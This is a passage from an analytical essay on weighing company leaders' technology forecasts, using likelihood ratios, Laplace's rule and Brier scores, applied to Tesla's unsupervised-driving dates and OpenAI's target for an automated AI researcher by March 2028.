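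Economy-wide effects usually take longest. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, and six years later it has around 4,000 vehicles in a country with roughly 280 million. AI should spread faster than that, but a leader who forecasts the end of most office work within two years is assuming both that agents will become dependable and that millions of organizations will quickly reorganize to use them. The self-driving record gives good reason to doubt both assumptions. It is little help in predicting what would happen if AI took over AI research, because self-driving cars don't design their successors.

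## Deciding how much weight a forecast deserves

A company leader's forecast is one piece of evidence about a date. Depending on who is speaking, it should move a listener a long way or hardly at all. A listener can work out roughly how far in five steps:

1. Fix the claim by writing down what has to happen, by when, and who decides whether it did.
2. Take a starting probability from a reference class of similar claims.
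3. Ask how likely the speaker was to say this if it were false.
4. Update the starting probability.
5. Compare the result with the decision at stake.

The first step is to establish exactly what the speaker is claiming, because the same words often cover an easy claim and a hard one. Tesla's "unsupervised" service in Austin opened on time with an employee in the passenger seat, but rides without one began seven months late. A listener who can't tell which version the speaker means should do the other steps for each.

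### How far a statement should move a listener

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks a capability has a 20 percent chance of arriving by a certain date, and then a company leader says it will. A habitual optimist would make that claim 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. A more selective leader would make it 60 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent if it were false. The table covers 100 such claims, 20 of them true.

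| | Habitual optimist | Selective leader |
|---|---|---|
| True claims for which the leader says "by then" | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False claims for which the leader says "by then" | 64 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Chance that the claim is true if the leader says it | 19 of 83, or 23% | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Chance that it is true if the leader doesn't say it | 1 of 17, or 6% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

The optimist's statement moves the listener by only three percentage points, but the selective leader's triples the probability. The number that measures this difference is the likelihood ratio, the chance of hearing the statement if it is true divided by the chance of hearing it if it is false. It is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, for the optimist and 0.60 ÷ 0.10, or 6, for the selective leader. To update, the listener multiplies the odds by it:

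odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.2 gives 0.3, a probability of 23 percent. Multiplying them by 6 gives 1.5, a probability of 60 percent.

Although the selective leader is less likely to speak up when the claim is true, this leader is more informative because he or she so rarely says "by then" when it is false. A sincere expert can still have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because someone who always believes the goal is near will always say so. The cheap-talk model gives the same result for a different reason, because a leader with a strong enough bias says "near" whatever the truth is.

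The bottom row of the table shows that when a habitual optimist declines to name a date, a listener should lower their estimate from 20 percent to 6 percent, a much bigger change than the optimist's forecast caused. In April 2026 Musk said unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "probably in the fourth quarter," according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026), though he added that he was just guessing. In October Tesla changed the date to the second quarter of 2027. Even someone who had given little weight to the first date should have taken its withdrawal seriously.

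Admissions against a speaker's own interest also deserve more weight than ordinary forecasts. Elluswamy, for example, conceded that Tesla's main obstacles were still technical when he could have blamed regulators.

A speaker's earlier forecasts give a rough estimate of how often they would make a false one. In most years since 2015, Musk has named a date no more than about two years away while the cars remained unready, so putting his rate at 80 percent is not harsh. If a speaker has no record, the listener has to guess from the speaker's incentives and audience. Three executives at one company giving the same date is hardly stronger evidence than one giving it, because they are probably all repeating the same internal plan.

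### Using a short record

Hudson Labs' list of Musk's early forecasts has 11 about autonomy, and one came true on time. The plain hit rate is 9 percent, but 11 forecasts are too few to pin down anybody's true rate. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, allows for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

chance that the next forecast comes true = (successes + 1) ÷ (forecasts + 2)

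For Musk, that is (1 + 1) ÷ (11 + 2), or about 15 percent. The rule also gives somebody with no successes so far a chance above zero.

The rule assumes that each forecast is a separate test, but most of Musk's were versions of one claim. Merging the obvious repeats leaves about eight forecasts, which raises the estimate to 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent. Treating all ten misses as one error leaves one success and one failure, for which the rule gives 50 percent.

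That last figure is far too high. It comes mostly from the rule itself, which gives a forecaster with no record a 50 percent chance of being right, a generous default for a hard technology with a deadline. When a record contains so few separate tests, a wider class of forecasts is a better starting point. Brooks's list included 18 self-driving forecasts that had come due, and he counted none as met. Laplace's rule then gives 5 percent, or 15 percent if a more lenient judge accepted two.

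A listener who starts from the speaker's own record should not also update on the forecast. The 15 percent estimates how often things happen when Musk says they will, so it already accounts for his forecast. The listener should apply the likelihood ratio for his statement only to a starting probability that ignores what he said, such as one based on how long similar projects took. With either starting point, the listener can still update on new evidence.

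It is also a mistake to judge one speaker by another's record. Musk's 15 percent is no guide to Legg, who has kept the same date since 2011 and gives it an even chance. It doesn't even fit Musk's own forecasts about factories and trucks, more than half of which eventually came true. A listener can reasonably consider what the speakers have in common, such as a financial interest in an early date. That justifies caution about Altman's or Amodei's forecasts, but it doesn't justify applying Musk's 15 percent to them.

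### Two open claims

Tesla and OpenAI each have a pending target date that outsiders care about. The ranges below are judgments. Each claim has a strict and a loose version.

| Claim | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio of new evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, strict: ordinary owners can add eligible cars to the driverless network by June 30, 2027 | 15–20% | 1.5–3 | 20–45% |
| Tesla, loose: at least one customer's car has joined by then | – | – | 50–70% |
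| OpenAI, strict: outsiders confirm an automated AI researcher by March 31, 2028 | 20% | 1–2.5 | 20–40% |
| OpenAI, loose: OpenAI says it has one by then | 60% | 1–2.5 | 60–80% |

Tesla gave its date in answer to shareholders who asked when unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars. Elluswamy said customers would get the robotaxis' software with version 15 of Full Self-Driving, "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). *Tesla aims to begin Cybercab deliveries to customers by years-end* (News, 2026) reports that he expected "some" customer-owned vehicles to join the fleet. "Some" and "around" are vague, which is why there are two versions of the forecast. Neither describes the car that buyers have been paying for since 2016, which would take its sleeping owner anywhere. Elluswamy gave no date for that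 car, and the chance of it arriving by June 2027 is a few percent at most.

The strict version starts at 15 to 20 percent, based on Musk's record on autonomy. Elluswamy gave the date, but he was speaking for the same company about the same product. The new evidence is that Tesla now runs robotaxis without a human monitor in parts of several Texas and Florida cities, which it could not do when Musk made those earlier forecasts. If Tesla were on course for June, such a service would almost certainly exist by now. It might also exist if Tesla were going to be late, because a company can clean, inspect and supervise its own cars long before it trusts cars owned by other people. If the chance of the service existing despite a delay is between one third and two thirds, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 to 3, and the probability rises to between 21 and 43 percent.

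The lower half of that range looks more likely, because the date keeps slipping. ClubAlfa's *Tesla, la guida (davvero) autonoma slitta al 2027* reports that in July 2025 Musk spoke of unsupervised driving for personal use, in certain areas, by the end of that year. Over the 15 months from then to October 2026, the deadline slipped by 18 months. In the six months after Musk's April guess, it slipped by six. Someone defending Tesla could instead start counting from January 2025. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Self-Driving Taxis Launching in Austin in June*, Musk said then that in 2026 owners would get unsupervised driving and be able to add their cars to the fleet. Counted from that statement, the deadline has slipped by only six months in 21 months.

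The release of version 15 is the main event to watch. Electrek reported that in April Musk hoped to release it before 2027 and was certain that it would be out early in 2027 at the latest. He also said that deploying unsupervised driving at large scale made little sense while Tesla knew major improvements were coming. If customers still don't have version 15 at the end of March 2027, the probability of the strict version should fall below 10 percent. A serious accident could have the same effect. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi's slow rollout gets explanation from Elon Musk* reports that Musk told analysts in July that regulators would "immediately clamp down" if a robotaxi injured even one person. The US safety regulator's investigation of the Cybercab, which began in September, matters less here because it is about whether a car with no steering wheel or pedals meets federal standards, and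 customers' cars have both.

The loose version of the forecast gets a 50 to 70 percent probability because Tesla decides who takes part. It could enroll a few loyal owners in June, much as it invited the first riders in Austin.

OpenAI's claim is vaguer. In October 2025 Altman said, "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. People call something plausible whether they give it a 20 percent chance or an 80 percent chance. By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming "strong progress" toward the goal, which isn't a forecast that it will get there. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* says that OpenAI clearly expects to hit the date, which is more than the company said.

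The strict version needs a test. In a reasonable one, outside researchers would draw a random sample of projects that take a skilled person at least a week. The system passes if it designs the experiments itself and completes most of the projects without a human rescuing it. People may still choose the goals and review the results.

The starting probabilities come from the eight forecasts by AI executives that have come due and can be scored. One came true on a strict reading and five on a loose one, so Laplace's rule gives 20 and 60 percent. These forecasts come from several executives, and the loose successes include OpenAI's research intern. That milestone is OpenAI's only one so far on automating research. Counting it as one success in one attempt would give 67 percent, but a single case is too little evidence to use alone.

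The best new evidence for the strict version is how quickly OpenAI's agents are improving. They completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, they would complete about 92 percent by March 2028. A researcher's projects last weeks, though, and involve deciding what to try next. High-level planning was still a rare use of OpenAI's agents between January and August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The article also notes that progress could slow as hard-to-automate tasks take up more of researchers' time. Someone who thinks planning will be the obstacle should treat the rapid gains on short tasks as nearly irrelevant, with a likelihood ratio of about 1, while someone who expects planning to improve along with everything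 else might use 2.5.

The listener's starting estimate matters more than either of those choices. Someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, might start at 50 percent and end between 50 and 71 percent. Someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might start at 10 percent and end between 10 and 22 percent. OpenAI's statements about its goal should move either person by less than the 40 points between their starting estimates.

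OpenAI chooses and grades the test for the loose version, so the main risk to the date is that the company stops work. It says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and it halted training more than once in 2026. A long pause could make OpenAI miss the date for a system it was technically able to build.

### The same probability, different decisions

An investor and a government can agree that a capability has a 15 percent chance of arriving by a certain date and still be right to make opposite decisions. In another invented example, the investor can pay $40 million for a stake that will be worth $100 million if the capability arrives on time and nothing if it doesn't. At 15 percent, the stake is worth $15 million on average, so the investor should refuse. The government can spend $2 billion on preparations that would prevent $50 billion of harm if the capability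 arrived on time. At 15 percent, they would prevent $7.5 billion on average, so the government should go ahead.

The break-even probability, which is the cost divided by the benefit if the capability arrives, is 40 percent for the investor and 4 percent for the government. A listener who knows the break-even also knows when to stop refining an estimate. A range of 20 to 45 percent is precise enough for this government because all of it lies above 4 percent. It isn't quite precise enough for the investor, whose break-even falls inside the range. The investor needs to find out whether the top of the range is realistic, or wait for a lower price.

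The $50 billion estimate of harm is the weak point in the government's calculation. A company that would benefit from new rules or public money can exaggerate the harm as easily as the date, and a large enough figure would justify preparing for almost anything. The estimate of harm therefore needs as much outside checking as the probability. Governments can also start with cheap preparations that would be useful under several possible dates, such as hiring people who can test the models.

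### What a developer can do to earn more weight

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its dates can make its record easier to score, and the most useful change is to attach a probability to each one. "Probably" can't be scored, but 70 percent can. The usual method is the Brier score, which the weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25.

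A leader who gave ten forecasts a 90 percent chance each and missed all of them would score 0.81, where lower is better. A leader who gave the same forecasts 20 percent each would score 0.04, having said that each one probably wouldn't come true. If two of the ten had come true, the scores would be 0.65 and 0.16. A sceptic who gave all ten no chance would then score 0.20, slightly worse than the leader who said 20 percent, so the method also penalizes people who dismiss every forecast.

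The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the true chance is *q*, the score they should expect from announcing *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, and so does false modesty. It can't stop a developer from forecasting only easy things, such as next week's software release, so outsiders should choose some of the questions and compare several forecasters on the same ones. Ten versions of one claim are no more independent for a Brier score than they are for Laplace's rule.

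A probability is of little use without criteria for judging whether the forecast came true. OpenAI admits that "we are still learning how to measure" research done by agents, which is fair, but it could publish a provisional test for March 2028 now and explain any later change. The test should measure results rather than AI usage, because a company could reach any usage target by spending more. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher who uses coding agents was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000 worth.

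Someone other than the developer should then decide whether the forecast came true. The developer should also keep a public list of all its past forecasts and their results. Brooks has done this alone every New Year's Day since 2018, so a company with thousands of employees could do it too.

A forecast deserves more weight if the forecaster stakes enough money on it that losing would hurt. People learned more about Christiano's views from his dozen bets than they would have from an interview. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars, but that is trivial to someone so rich. Tesla would be taking a more serious risk if it promised to refund customers should unsupervised driving not reach their cars by a stated date. The company seems far from making such a promise. Shareholders' fifth most popular question for the October call, backed by about 653,000 shares, was when owners with HW3 computers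 would learn whether they could upgrade for free. Lambert found that Tesla skipped it while answering less popular ones.

High financial stakes can also lead a company to meet a June deadline by launching a car that isn't ready, or by putting an employee in the passenger seat. Basing part of executives' pay on their Brier scores would be safer than paying them for hitting dates, because they could protect their scores by lowering the probability when a project ran into trouble.

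### What AI companies do in 2026

AI companies do some of this, though none is known to do all of it.

| Practice | Closest example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State probabilities | Legg and Hassabis give AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and 2030 | These are individuals' remarks, and their definitions differ |
| Fix resolution criteria | OpenAI has defined its research intern | The definition sets no limit on human help |
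| Let outsiders judge | METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic | Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from the public report |
| Publish old forecasts with results | OpenAI reported on its September 2026 goal | It covers one goal, and OpenAI did the scoring |
| Stake money on a date | No clear example | Spending on data centers pays off under many different dates |

Independent judging of whether forecasts came true may improve soonest. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could judge far better than the public whether OpenAI has an automated researcher. But both companies made the pledge as part of a debate about safety and the pace of development, and checking executives' predicted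 dates would be an additional task. To do it usefully, the evaluators would need to see failures as well as successes and be free to publish conclusions the company dislikes.

OpenAI has also called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose their progress toward recursive self-improvement, Help Net Security reports. Such a law would help outsiders score forecasts even if no executive ever stated a probability. It would also partly answer the usual objection about secrecy, since disclosing progress puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors must do the same.

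Secrecy is still a problem, because competitors could learn from a precise forecast, such as a 70 percent chance that a new training method will work by June, what the company is trying and how well it is going. The company could give the forecast to an outside evaluator in a sealed file and publish it after the deadline. This wouldn't help listeners judge the date the company is currently announcing, but they would gradually learn how good its forecasts were. The company would have to give the evaluator every forecast in advance, because otherwise it could later publish only the ones that came true.

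A more worrying objection is that credible forecasts could speed up a race between developers. If a developer with an excellent record announced an 80 percent chance of AGI within two years, its competitors might cut back on safety testing to catch up, and governments might urge them on. Executives without such a record already announce similar dates, and an honest probability would often be less exciting than these announcements. But people take the announcements less seriously partly because the speakers have been wrong before, and they would lose that reason to stay calm if forecasts improved. Giving the most sensitive forecasts only to regulators and evaluators would reduce the danger, but investors, workers and everyone else would still have to use the public ones.

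Developers may also reasonably fear that a clear forecast will be held against them. A leader who says 70 percent and misses gets a bad headline that saying "soon" would have avoided, and a future plaintiff could quote a precise test of whether the forecast came true. Listeners can change this by giving "soon" no weight and treating a missed 70 percent forecast as ordinary, since three in ten such forecasts should miss.
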